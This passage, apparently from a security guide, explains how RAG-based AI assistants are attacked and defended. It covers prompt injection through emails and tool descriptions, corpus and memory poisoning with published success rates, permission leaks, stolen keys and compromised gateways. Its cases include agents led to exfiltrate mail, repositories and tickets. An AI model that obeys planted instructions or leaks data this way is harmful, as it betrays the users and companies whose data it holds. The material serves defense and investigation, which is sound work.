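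A single planted email can give the attacker 200 attempts, because each request that retrieves it counts as one. Those 200 requests are only 0.4% of the purchasing assistant's daily traffic. RAG spraying makes it easier to reach 200 retrievals.

Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula can overestimate how much repetition helps an attacker. For Opus 4.6, with a success rate of 17.8% on the first attempt, it predicts about 79% after eight attempts and practically 100% after 200. Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and nearly always failed in others. In an extreme case, an average of 0.5% could come from an attack that always works in one scenario out of 200 and never works in the other 199, so repeating it would gain the attacker nothing. For a fixed attack, the 63% is therefore an upper bound, and the true figure could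 be as low as 0.5%.

Attackers who learn from failed attempts can succeed more often than those who repeat a fixed attack. The ReLeak researchers had AI agents write test scenarios, analyze Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, according to Antipov. A company therefore can't estimate its yearly risk of a breach from a low attack success rate on a benchmark alone. It also needs to know how many requests would retrieve a planted message and whether an attacker could see which attempts had failed.

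### Defenses and their limits

An input classifier is a separate model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injected instruction. It stops crude attempts. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft's classifier would have caught an email that openly told Copilot to ignore its instructions and send data away. EchoLeak and ReLeak got past it with better wording.

Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training data and the many ways to phrase an instruction. Supplier mail makes the task harder because it is full of legitimate requests. "Please update our contact address" can be a routine notice or an attack, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell which. The purchasing assistant inserts 300,000 chunks a day into prompts. If a classifier flagged one harmless chunk in a thousand, someone would have to deal with 300 false alarms a day.

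Developers can also mark untrusted text, for example with tags around every outside email, and instruct the model to treat that text as data. Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested several forms of marking in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Attack success rates on GPT models fell from more than 50% to less than 2%.

Those attacks were not designed to defeat the marking. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues designed attacks to defeat 12 published defenses, including spotlighting and several classifiers, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. This agrees with the measurements by Ye and colleagues, in which writing style outweighed the role label inside the model. Marking takes little effort and is worth having, but a builder shouldn't count on the 2% figure.

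Separating planning from untrusted data is a more thorough change. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that the basic flaw is that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". With separate planning, Dana's request would run like this:

1. A planning model sees her question and the tool descriptions, but no chunks. It writes a plan to find Northmoor's message about order 4471, extract the delivery date and enter it in Northmoor's record.
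2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns a date.
3. The orchestrator checks that the result is a date and carries out the plan.

An instruction in the message can't add a step, because the plan already exists when the second model reads the message. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind, CaMeL, which also tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before a tool runs. In the paper's tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard agent benchmark with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

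This defense makes the assistant less flexible. If Dana asks it to do whatever Northmoor's latest email requires, no model can write the plan before reading the email. Developers also have to write and maintain the security rules, and a false delivery date still passes the check. Some companies may prefer to keep outside mail away from the assistant altogether. Microsoft's patches after EchoLeak reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages, but Reddy and Gujral point out that this can remove relevant information from answers.

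Blocking the routes by which data can leave can prevent a leak even after the model has followed the planted text. In EchoLeak, the content security policy (CSP) stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, and the researchers succeeded only because they found an exception to it.

The weak point of this defense is its exceptions. Teams and Bing are legitimate services, but both would fetch an address that an attacker had chosen. Varonis advises companies to treat every permitted site that does this as a possible route for data to leave, and to sanitize each answer before the browser displays any of it. Each new feature also needs its own review, since the ReLeak researchers got data out through file creation and code execution. For the purchasing assistant, the safest choice is to load no outside images and to show web addresses as unclickable text.

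A builder with limited time should start by restricting the ways data can leave the system, because this defense doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. It doesn't prevent an attacker from changing bank account details, though. That requires a check on the tool call itself, such as having a second employee confirm the new details by phone.

### The traces an attack leaves

Each step leaves evidence if the application records it. The table lists what an investigator can look for and what may hide it.

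| Step | Trace | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | Outside text that asks for information beyond its own contents, such as other messages or documents | Wording that seems to address a human reader |
| Retrieval | One outside message that turns up for questions on unrelated subjects, often with several chunks at once | A log that keeps only the question and the answer |
| Model output | A web address with a long or encoded value in it, or a tool call that the question doesn't explain | A filter that changes the answer before the application stores it |
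| Effect | A request to a permitted site that contains a second web address, a new file, or a changed record | Forwarding by the provider's servers, which the company's network logs don't cover |

The planting trace comes from a request for the most sensitive item in somebody else's documents, which Ravia considers the main warning sign in EchoLeak. A genuine message from Northmoor has no reason to make that request. Ravia's team calls the result an LLM scope violation, meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

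Missing citations are another clue to hidden instructions. The EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so it would not have appeared in the list of sources under the answer. An investigator can compare the chunks included in the prompt with the sources cited in the answer. Models often leave out a chunk for harmless reasons, so an uncited chunk proves little by itself, but it is worth investigating if it came from an unknown sender and the same request also produced an outside web address.

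In a case like SearchLeak, the stored answer can mislead investigators. The final version showed the image code as harmless text, although the browser had already loaded the image. The application therefore has to record the model's output before any filter changes it. The instructions would be in the web address that opened the search page. The Hacker News (2026) recommends checking that address for HTML or encoded text, and looking for unusual requests to Bing's image services.

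An attack can also take effect after the trace of the request is complete. In ReLeak's file variant, the data left minutes after the conversation had ended. If the purchasing assistant created files, each one would need the ID of the trace that produced it, as the supplier records do.

Failed attempts leave the same traces as successful ones, up to the point where they fail. Suppose a planted message works on the 200th request that retrieves it. The retrieval records hold 199 earlier requests with the same message ID, any of which could have led someone to the message before it did harm. After the breach, searching the records for that ID shows which other employees' requests retrieved the message, and the investigator has to check each of those requests for a leak.

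## Poisoned documents, poisoned memory and retrieval beyond permission

A planted document can mislead an assistant without containing an instruction. Suppose Halden Seals, another supplier, uploads a data sheet to the supplier portal that falsely says the company has approved Halden's H7 gasket for steam lines. The approved gasket is the G3. If a buyer asks the purchasing assistant which gasket to order and it answers "H7", the attack has worked. A classifier that looks for injected instructions would miss it because the data sheet contains none. This is an example of corpus poisoning.

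### Two conditions for a poisoned text

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that a planted text has to meet. Let $q$ be the target question, $D$ the document store, $p$ the planted text and $a^{*}$ the answer the attacker wants. Under the retrieval condition, $p$ must rank among the $K$ texts most similar to the question:

$$p\in \mathrm{Top}_K\bigl(q,\;D\cup\{p\}\bigr)$$

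Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer when $p$ is the only text it reads:

$$\mathrm{LLM}\bigl(q,\;\{p\}\bigr)=a^{*}$$

A text that persuades the model alone is more likely to do so beside other texts. The attack as a whole succeeds if the model still gives that answer after reading all $K$ retrieved texts:

$$\mathrm{LLM}\bigl(q,\;\mathrm{Top}_K(q,\;D\cup\{p\})\bigr)=a^{*}$$

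The purchasing assistant inserts six chunks into the prompt, so $K=6$. The table gives invented similarity scores for the question "Which gasket is approved for steam lines?"

| Chunk | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted Halden data sheet | 0.83 | – | 1 |
| Engineering's message approving the G3 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |
| Order confirmation for G3 gaskets | 0.64 | 2 | 3 |
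| Page from a gasket catalogue | 0.60 | 3 | 4 |
| Message about steam-line maintenance | 0.57 | 4 | 5 |
| Message about a late gasket delivery | 0.55 | 5 | 6 |
| Quotation for pipe fittings | 0.52 | 6 | 7 |

The data sheet would have entered the prompt with any score above 0.52. Five planted texts with scores around 0.83 would take five of the six places, leaving only Engineering's message to contradict them.

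The two conditions can conflict because a copy of the question would score highest but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to match the question and one to supply the false answer. They tested their attack on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, with a store of 2,681,468 clean texts. In one setting, where the attacker knew nothing about the embedding model, five planted texts per question produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The size of the store gave little protection because a planted text only has to outrank the few texts on the same subject.

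### How much correct text the store holds

If that explanation is right, more correct text on the subject should weaken the attack. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 13 attacks in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They created medium and large expansions of standard question sets by adding texts that contain the right answer. The model, GPT-4o-mini, read the top five retrieved texts.

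| Question set and attack | Original store | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Natural Questions, CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| MS-MARCO, PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| MS-MARCO, CorruptRAG-AK | 96% | 66% | 44% |

PoisonedRAG reached 62% on the original store, compared with 97% in the earlier paper. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a change of model, since PaLM 2, used in 2024, is no longer available.

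In the original Natural Questions store, most questions retrieved only one correct text. The expansions supplied several, often with higher similarity scores. Similarly, in the gasket example, a planted text with a score of 0.58 would rank fourth and reach the prompt. If three more documents confirming the G3 scored 0.68, 0.66 and 0.62, the planted text would drop to seventh and stay out of the prompt.

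A company can't rely on this protection, because many of its facts are recorded in only one place. For example, Northmoor's delivery date for order 4471 may appear in a single message. For a question about that date, the company's store is more like the original stores than the expanded ones.

CorruptRAG-AK holds up better because its text calls the correct answer outdated as well as giving a false one, so the correct texts in the prompt no longer contradict it. This would look normal in a purchasing department, because suppliers often replace price lists and part numbers.

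*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea with invented events that explain the change and invented authorities that confirm it. With one planted document per question, success ranged from 61% to 91% across three question sets and four small models. But the store for Natural Questions held 100 planted passages and only 115 to 127 clean ones, so the 86% to 91% success measured there reflects how persuasive the text is more than how easily a real search would find it.

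### What the search pipeline filters out

Researchers tested most early attacks against a plain similarity search. Many companies add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate text and reorders the candidates. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8% on Natural Questions. The success rate of an attack that labels the right answer outdated fell from 85.8% to 3.0%. The team trained the reranker only on harmless documents. They also appended the question to every candidate before reranking, which cancels the advantage a planted text gains by copying the question.

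They then wrote passages in the confident, narrowly focused style that rerankers score highly, and changed about 1% of the characters to raise the scores further. Five such passages restored the success rate to 72.2%, and a single one reached 58.6%. Without the character changes, which require access to a reranker's parameters, five passages still reached 63.0%. These main results come from small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the drop and recovery may differ in the models companies usually buy.

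Chunking can also make an attack fail. An attacker who tunes a whole document doesn't control where the indexing job cuts it, and the part that matches the question can end up in a different chunk from the false answer. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that an attack's success depends heavily on chunk size and reranking, and presents an attack designed to survive both. A short planted text avoids being split because it fits in one chunk.

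Hybrid search is a cheaper change. It combines embedding similarity $v$ with a keyword score $b$, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\alpha v+(1-\alpha)b$$

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested pairs of planted documents that work only if the search returns both. He tuned them against the embedding model and added them to a store of 67,941 security questions and answers. Similarity search returned both documents in 19 of 50 attacks, and hybrid search in none. When he tuned the documents for keywords as well, 20% to 44% of attacks succeeded, though in a smaller store of 2,000 documents. Hybrid search should help least against a text that repeats the user's question, because it also matches the keywords.

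Some defenses look for poisoned text among the results. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes retrieving more texts than the model needs and discarding suspicious ones. The system splits each text in two and measures how predictable each half is to a language model, because a text assembled from two parts often changes in the middle. It also discards texts that are unusually similar to the question, which could remove a genuine message that answers the question directly.

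The strongest defense in the 2025 benchmark, TrustRAG, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%. Against the newer attack by Yang and colleagues, the success rate was still 48%, and answering 100 questions took almost 17 minutes instead of just over three. A filter's results against older attacks are therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop newer ones.

### Newer models

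Models differ in how readily they repeat planted content. Thornton tested five models on 15 attack scenarios each, placing the two planted documents directly in the prompt with five harmless ones. GPT-5.3 repeated usable attack instructions in 7 scenarios (46.7%) and Llama 4 in 14 (93.3%). With 15 scenarios, one different outcome changes a model's rate by almost seven percentage points. All five models also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

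These rates overstate the risk of a complete attack because they leave out the retrieval condition. But they may also understate it, because Thornton's planted documents contained harmful advice, such as how to get around a login, which safety training teaches models to refuse. A false gasket approval gives a model no such reason to refuse. Better models can notice conflicts between sources, but only if the prompt contains another source on the same question.

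### Can an outsider really write to the store?

All these experiments start with the attacker's text already in the store. Lu and colleagues say they do not examine whether a real deployment grants such access. *ShieldRAG* (2026) links the assumption to open or weakly governed sources, and Zou and colleagues mention an insider who adds texts to a company's private store.

The assumption is realistic for the purchasing assistant, because anyone can send mail and every supplier can upload documents. A message to Dana can affect only searches that run with her permissions, while a portal document can affect every buyer who is allowed to open supplier files. To use the portal, the attacker must be a supplier or steal a supplier's login, which leaves a name or an account to investigate.

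The attacker also has to guess the question. In most tests, the attacker knows the exact wording, but an attack can still succeed without it. When Yang and colleagues rephrased the questions before the search, the success rate of their strongest attack fell only from 72.2% to 63.8%. Buyers' questions about payment terms, approvals and bank details are also easy to predict.

A store that holds only reviewed documents is much harder to poison, since the attacker needs a dishonest employee or a stolen account. A builder can keep supplier mail and still get this protection for questions about approvals. The orchestrator could restrict those searches to documents marked as signed off by Engineering. The Halden data sheet would then never reach the prompt for those questions, whatever its similarity score.

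### Memory that carries an attack into later sessions

Some assistants save facts and preferences from one session and insert them in the prompts of later sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an entry into this saved memory. The attacker's text then has to reach the model only once, because the assistant inserts the saved entry in later prompts without needing a search to find it.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), published on August 18, describes such an attack on Microsoft Copilot Personal, the consumer product, which is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The memory part works like this:

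1. The attacker publishes a web page with an ordinary article and hidden instructions.
2. The victim asks Copilot to summarize the page, and Copilot fetches all of its text, including the hidden part.
3. The model follows the instructions and calls the tool that saves a memory.
4. The victim reads a normal summary.
5. In later conversations, the saved text is part of what the model reads.

In one demonstration, the memory planted in Copilot was that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. The other two flaws in CoSnitch let a single click on a link run a prompt and send data from connected mail and files to an outside server. Microsoft had known of the problem since December 2025 and patched it on the day Varonis published. Varonis has seen no evidence of real attacks. The chain is CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack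 Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

The enterprise product had a similar weakness. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026) describes a Word document that contained a biography of Albert Einstein and a planted instruction. After summarizing the document, Copilot asked whether the information was helpful, and either answer made it save a memory. From then on, when the user pasted a password into a new conversation, Copilot displayed a preview that requested a font from the attacker's server, with the password in the address. Planted text could also delete memories, which would let an attacker remove the evidence. Microsoft reported the memory flaws fixed in December 2025.

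Attempts to poison an assistant's memory are common outside research. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* reports that the promotional links described earlier appeared in 60 days of email traffic, and that free tools generate them. Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't say how many left a lasting entry in an assistant's memory.

### Why the delay matters to an investigator

As with Northmoor's changed contact address, the investigator has to look for the earlier session that created the memory. The user may not remember that session, and a saved memory can look like the user's own preference. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks a summary link and, weeks later, signs a contract on the assistant's biased advice.

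By then the record may be gone. If the company keeps logs for $R$ days, the write is still on record only if

$$R\ \ge\ t_{\text{noticed}}-t_{\text{written}}$$

Suppose a planted message changes Northmoor's contact address on day 0, the assistant mails the price list to the attacker on day 14, and someone notices on day 40. Logs kept for 30 days still show the mailing but not who changed the address. Microsoft's suggested searches for poisoned links also cover at most 30 days of raw events.

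Varonis points out that a planted memory survives the usual response to a compromised account: changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories saved from it. Investigators need to check every session from when the memory was written until it was removed.

Varonis says the write leaves "no forensic footprint" that security tools would flag. Microsoft partly confirms this for the enterprise product, documenting that memory actions create no entries in Purview, its audit system. Administrators can still search users' saved memories, which sit in a hidden mailbox folder, but this shows only the current contents, not how they got there. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM569612* (2026) announced a way to keep earlier versions of memories, planned for September 2026. A company that builds its own assistant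 can record these writes, because its own orchestrator runs the tool call that saves a memory.

The purchasing assistant has no separate memory, but supplier records act as one when it copies values from mail into them. A false entry can even record a safety check that never happened, such as a phone call confirming Northmoor's new bank details. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) counters this by letting an agent skip a check only if a separate log, which the attacker can't write to, shows that the check ran.

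### Permissions that the index gets wrong

An assistant can also reveal confidential data when nobody has planted anything. The index holds everyone's files, so confidentiality depends on the permission filter. A common design copies each document's permissions into the index. Let $A_{\text{index}}(u)$ be the documents that the index lets user $u$ search, and $A_{\text{source}}(u,t)$ those that the original system lets the user open at time $t$. The documents exposed by mistake are

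$$E(u,t)=A_{\text{index}}(u)\setminus A_{\text{source}}(u,t)$$

If Dana moves to another department at 9 a.m. and loses access to 1,200 contracts, but the index doesn't update its permissions until midnight, the assistant can still quote those contracts to her for 15 hours. If the update job fails without an alert, the assistant can keep quoting them for months.

A public case with the same cause came to light in February 2025. The security company Lasso found that Copilot could return content from more than 20,000 GitHub code repositories that their owners had since made private. Bing had stored copies while the repositories were public, and Copilot could still read them. Lasso noticed because one of its own private repositories turned up. These copies came from a web search engine, but a company's internal index can also keep a copy of a document after the permission to read it has been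 withdrawn.

The alternative is to ask the original system at the moment of the search.

| | Permissions copied at indexing | Permissions checked at query time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | The search skips chunks that the copied list forbids | The search runs first, then the source system confirms each result | The copied list narrows the search, then the source confirms the chunks chosen for the prompt |
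| After access is withdrawn | Leaks until the next update | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once |
| After access is granted | Document missing until the next update | Available at once | Document missing until the next update |
| Checks per day for the purchasing assistant | None at the source | 1,000,000 (20 chunks per request) | 300,000 (six chunks per request) |
| Typical problem | Stale or incomplete lists | Too few results left, slower answers | More code to maintain |

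If Dana is allowed to open only one in ten of the matching chunks, a search that returns 20 leaves her with two on average. Using both checks avoids most of this shortage, and 300,000 checks a day is about 3.5 a second, which most document systems can handle. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also lists AC-RAG, a research method for enforcing detailed permissions on retrieved text. None of these checks covers text that has already left the store, so an answer saved in a conversation or a memory stays readable after Dana loses access to its source.

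The consequences are worse when several companies share an index. A software vendor may keep all its customers' chunks together and add a customer ID to every search. If one code path omits the ID, a search can return other customers' chunks, and a competitor's contract may well rank near the top because customers in the same industry have similar documents. In June 2025 the work-management company Asana told customers that a flaw in its new MCP server could have shown data from one organization to users in another. The flaw affected about 1,000 customers, and Asana took the server offline while fixing it. A separate index for each customer costs more to run, but it prevents a missing filter from exposing one customer's documents to another.

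An attacker who gets direct access to the vector database, which holds the embeddings and often the chunks' text, bypasses the filter. In 2024, researchers at Legit Security found about 30 such servers on the open internet that held company or private data and required no login. Anyone who can also write to the database can poison it without sending an email. The orchestrator records nothing in such an attack, so investigators need the database's own access log.

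Sometimes every check works but the permissions are too broad. Suppose a manager once shared a salary spreadsheet with everyone in the company, and nobody noticed because nobody knew where it was. When Dana asks the assistant what buyers earn, it finds the spreadsheet by its subject and quotes it. The logs show an authorized user reading a permitted file. The investigator needs the file system's records to find out who shared the spreadsheet and when. The company also has to correct the sharing in the file system, because removing the file from the index would leave it open to anyone with the link.

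## Misuse of tools, credentials and third-party components

A misleading answer causes damage only when someone acts on it. But when an assistant has tools, the orchestrator acts on the model's output directly, often before anyone has read it.

Suppose a planted email says that Northmoor Valves has changed banks, and the model outputs this tool call:

```
{"tool": "update_supplier",
 "arguments": {"supplier_id": 2207,
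               "field": "bank_account",
               "value": "EXAMPLE-0000-0000"}}
```

The model has chosen the tool, the supplier, the field and the value. The orchestrator checks that the tool and the supplier exist and that the value has the form of an account number. It then runs the update with its own login, and the database accepts it because that login has permission to change supplier records. None of these checks verifies that Northmoor really changed banks, so the company's next payment to Northmoor goes to the attacker.

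### A shared account and a narrow token compared

To see how much the orchestrator's permissions matter, suppose the company has 4,000 supplier records with 30 fields each. Dana manages 60 of those suppliers, and buyers need the assistant to change only the delivery date and notes fields.

In one design, the orchestrator signs in to the mail system and the database with a single service account for all users. In the other, it uses OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard, to get a new token for each of Dana's requests. The orchestrator sends proof of Dana's login and of its own identity to the company's identity service. The service returns a short-lived token that names Dana as the user and the assistant as the party acting for her, and lists the permitted operations. The database still has to look up which suppliers Dana manages.

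| | Shared service account | Dana's narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Fields a wrong call could change | 4,000 × 30 = 120,000 | 60 × 2 = 120 |
| Mailboxes it could read | Every buyer's | Dana's |
| Useful life if stolen | Until someone changes the password | Ten minutes |
| Change to Northmoor's bank account | Accepted | Refused |
| False delivery date for Northmoor | Accepted | Accepted |

The database's log also differs. With the shared account, the bank change might appear like this:

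```
09:14:11 user=svc-assistant UPDATE supplier=2207 field=bank_account OK
```

With the narrow token, the same attempt leaves more to work with:

```
09:14:11 user=dana actor=assistant trace=7c1e UPDATE supplier=2207 field=bank_account DENIED
```

An investigator who has only the shared account's entry must match it to a request by time. If each of the 50,000 daily requests updates one record and the work falls within ten hours, the database receives about 1.4 updates a second. If the clocks may differ by two seconds in either direction, five or six updates fall within the four-second window. The supplier number may narrow these down, but only if the orchestrator recorded it.

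Forwarding Dana's ordinary login token would instead make the database record only Dana, as though she had typed the change herself. The MCP specification forbids servers from passing a client's token on to another service, partly because that service's log would then name the wrong source.

### Tool descriptions and results from MCP servers

When an application connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The application usually copies these descriptions into the prompt. The server's operator can therefore write text that the model reads in every request, including requests that don't use that server's tools.

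In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that used a tool's description. It built a server with a tool that supposedly supplied a random fact of the day. After the user had approved the tool, the server changed the tool's description to include instructions about a different server, which sent WhatsApp messages. The model then used the genuine WhatsApp server to send the user's message history to the attacker's number. The WhatsApp server's log would show only a valid call from an authorized user. To find out why the model made the call, an investigator needs the version of the description that was in the prompt at the time.

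A tool's results can also carry instructions into the next model call. In May 2025 Invariant Labs planted instructions in an issue in a public GitHub repository. When a developer asked an agent to review the open issues, the agent fetched the text through GitHub's MCP server. The agent then read the developer's private repositories and copied data from them into a public pull request. The attack worked without a malicious server because the server returned text written by an outsider and the developer's token covered both the public and the private repositories.

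The orchestrator can catch changed tool descriptions by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the approved text, and refusing any tool whose hash no longer matches. This doesn't detect changes to the server's code. In September 2025, Koi Security found that postmark-mcp, a package that lets models send email, had been clean for 15 versions before the next version added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the package developer's address. The tool's purpose and the model's calls still looked normal.

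If the purchasing assistant had used that package, the orchestrator would have recorded a message to Northmoor, while the email provider's log would have shown a second recipient. An investigator would find the theft by comparing the two logs. A company that runs the server itself can pin the package version and review each update, but it can't do this for a server that someone else operates.

### Atlassian Rovo and the tool that stayed on

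Administrators can turn off features that send data outside the company, but a setting may cover less than its name suggests. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, describes such a gap in Rovo, an assistant that works across Atlassian's products, including Jira (work tickets) and Confluence (documents).

In the demonstration, a user uploaded a guide containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organize some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence for the task. It then followed the hidden instructions, adding what it had found to a web address on the attacker's server and opening that address. The server recorded the request, including the tickets and documents it contained. Rovo never asked the user for approval.

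The attack worked even when an administrator had disabled web search for the whole organization. That setting removed Rovo's search tool but left the tool for opening search results, so Rovo could still send requests to any address the model composed.

PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack. The user in the demonstration had to upload the file, but support tickets and connected outside services could deliver the same instructions without an upload. PromptArmor reported the flaw on May 23 and received a case number and an acknowledgement. Its follow-ups went unanswered for more than two months, and it then published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable. Rovo also displayed images from URLs in its answers, which gave attackers another way to extract data.

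When the user reopened the chat, it showed the suggested ticket changes and no sign of the attack, so an investigator can't rely on the saved conversation. Rovo runs in Atlassian's cloud, so a customer's own firewall would probably not see the request either. The useful evidence would be a list of the tools available to the model in that request and the full address it opened.

### The hijacked AI tool in the Binance theft

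On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) recounts Binance's incident report, according to which an internal AI tool was central to the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| June | Engineer A, who works on Binance's wallets, downloads a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance replaces the computer and the credentials, but the attackers have learned about the wallet team. |
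| September | Engineer B goes through fake job interviews and runs an "assignment" that contains malware on a work computer. |
| October 20 | From B's computer, the attackers use the internal AI tool to compromise the computers of engineers A and C. On A's computer they find a token for deploying software. |
| October 29, 17:15 to 19:56 | On C's computer, they use A's stolen credentials to deploy a container (a packaged program) and start a malicious script. |
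| October 29, 20:05 to 20:09 | Five wallets send 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, to the attackers. |

The last unauthorized transfer came at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls.

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques, which could mean that the attackers altered the tool, manipulated it with text, or used it in the same way engineer B could. The published accounts don't establish what the tool did, which permissions it had, or whether a model chose any of the steps. Nothing published so far shows that the attackers used prompt injection.

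Accounts also differ on how much the tool mattered. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) first says that the hackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. It later says that the tool only gave them access to the two wallet developers' systems, and that they used stolen credentials to reach the wallets nine days later. The other accounts agree with this narrower version.

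Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps, including an overly broad deployment permission, required a model. His reading is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the attackers could have reached the two computers without the tool. Nearly everything known about the attack comes from Binance, which has said that an independent expert will review its response, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026).

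The log from October 20 would have been the most important one for a company with a similar tool to monitor. It would probably have shown engineer B's valid account in use on engineer B's own computer. With a record of which other computers the tool reached, and for whom, Binance could have had nine days' warning.

### Stolen model keys and connector tokens

A provider accepts a model API key as proof that a request comes from its customer, so anyone who copies the key can use it. In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of a group it calls Storm-2139, who had collected customers' exposed keys for its Azure OpenAI service. They sold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's usage records would link these requests to the customers who owned the keys.

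A bill may not reveal that a key has been stolen. If a thief made 5,000 calls a day with the purchasing assistant's key, the daily total would rise from 150,000 to 155,000, or 3.3%, which could look like ordinary growth. Comparing the provider's count with the orchestrator's would reveal 5,000 calls with no trace. A separate key for each application makes this comparison possible, since applications that share a key also share its usage total.

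Some attackers with stolen cloud credentials first check whether the account records its prompts, as the security company Sysdig described in 2024. The cloud provider's audit log can record that check, which gives defenders an early sign of theft.

A connector token lets an application access another of a company's systems, such as mail or customer records. Between August 8 and 18, 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, a chat assistant for company websites, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google, which investigated the thefts, said more than 700 organizations may have been affected. The attackers searched the copied records for passwords and cloud keys that would give them access to other systems.

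The attackers didn't need to log in as an employee or pass a second-factor check, because the customers had already authorized Drift. Salesforce's logs recorded the activity under the Drift connection. The attackers deleted their query jobs, but Google found that the logs were intact.

The same theft from the purchasing assistant would show up as mail access in the assistant's name without a matching trace. The narrow token from the earlier comparison would limit the thief to Dana's mailbox for ten minutes. These limits would offer little protection if the thief also stole the long-lived credential that the orchestrator uses to request such tokens.

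### Compromised packages and gateways

Many applications send every prompt through a gateway, software that gives developers one interface to several model providers. The gateway usually holds the keys for all of those providers. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway package, has over 95 million downloads a month, according to Paganini (2026), in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*.

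On March 24, 2026, a group known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. The code collected login keys, cloud credentials and configuration files that often hold passwords. It also installed a backdoor that could download more malware, and it had tools for spreading through Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines.

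The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that many developers run automatically when they build software, as the UAE Cyber Security Council also concluded. Aqua, the company behind Trivy, had replaced its credentials after an earlier attack but didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua's explanation that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the replacements. A company that learns one of its assistant's keys was stolen faces the same risk if it replaces its keys one by one.

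An investigation starts with finding out which version ran. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2* (2026), lists versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 as affected. If the purchasing assistant had recorded its gateway version with each request, the company could identify every request that passed through those versions. Removing the package would not be enough, because the attacker could already have copied every credential on the machine.

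The malware targeted credentials, but a compromised gateway could also copy prompts or alter the model's responses before the orchestrator receives them, because it handles all 150,000 daily model calls. Any log the gateway writes would then be unreliable. The orchestrator can keep its own record of what it sent and received, and an investigator can compare this with the model provider's record if the provider keeps one.

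### Approval, permissions and allowlists

Human approval lets a person check a tool call before it takes effect, but it doesn't scale to every action. Spending ten seconds on each of the purchasing assistant's 50,000 daily updates would take 139 hours a day, or about 17 full-time employees. The company has to reserve approval for a few actions, such as changing bank details or writing to a new address.

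People also get used to approving actions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness. The display can also hide part of what the user is approving. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the user had to confirm the message, but a long run of spaces pushed the stolen text out of view.

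Even a careful approver can fail if the approval screen shows only what the model read. Dana might open the planted email, see that it announces a new bank account, and approve the change. Calling a number the company already had on file would give her information the attacker doesn't control.

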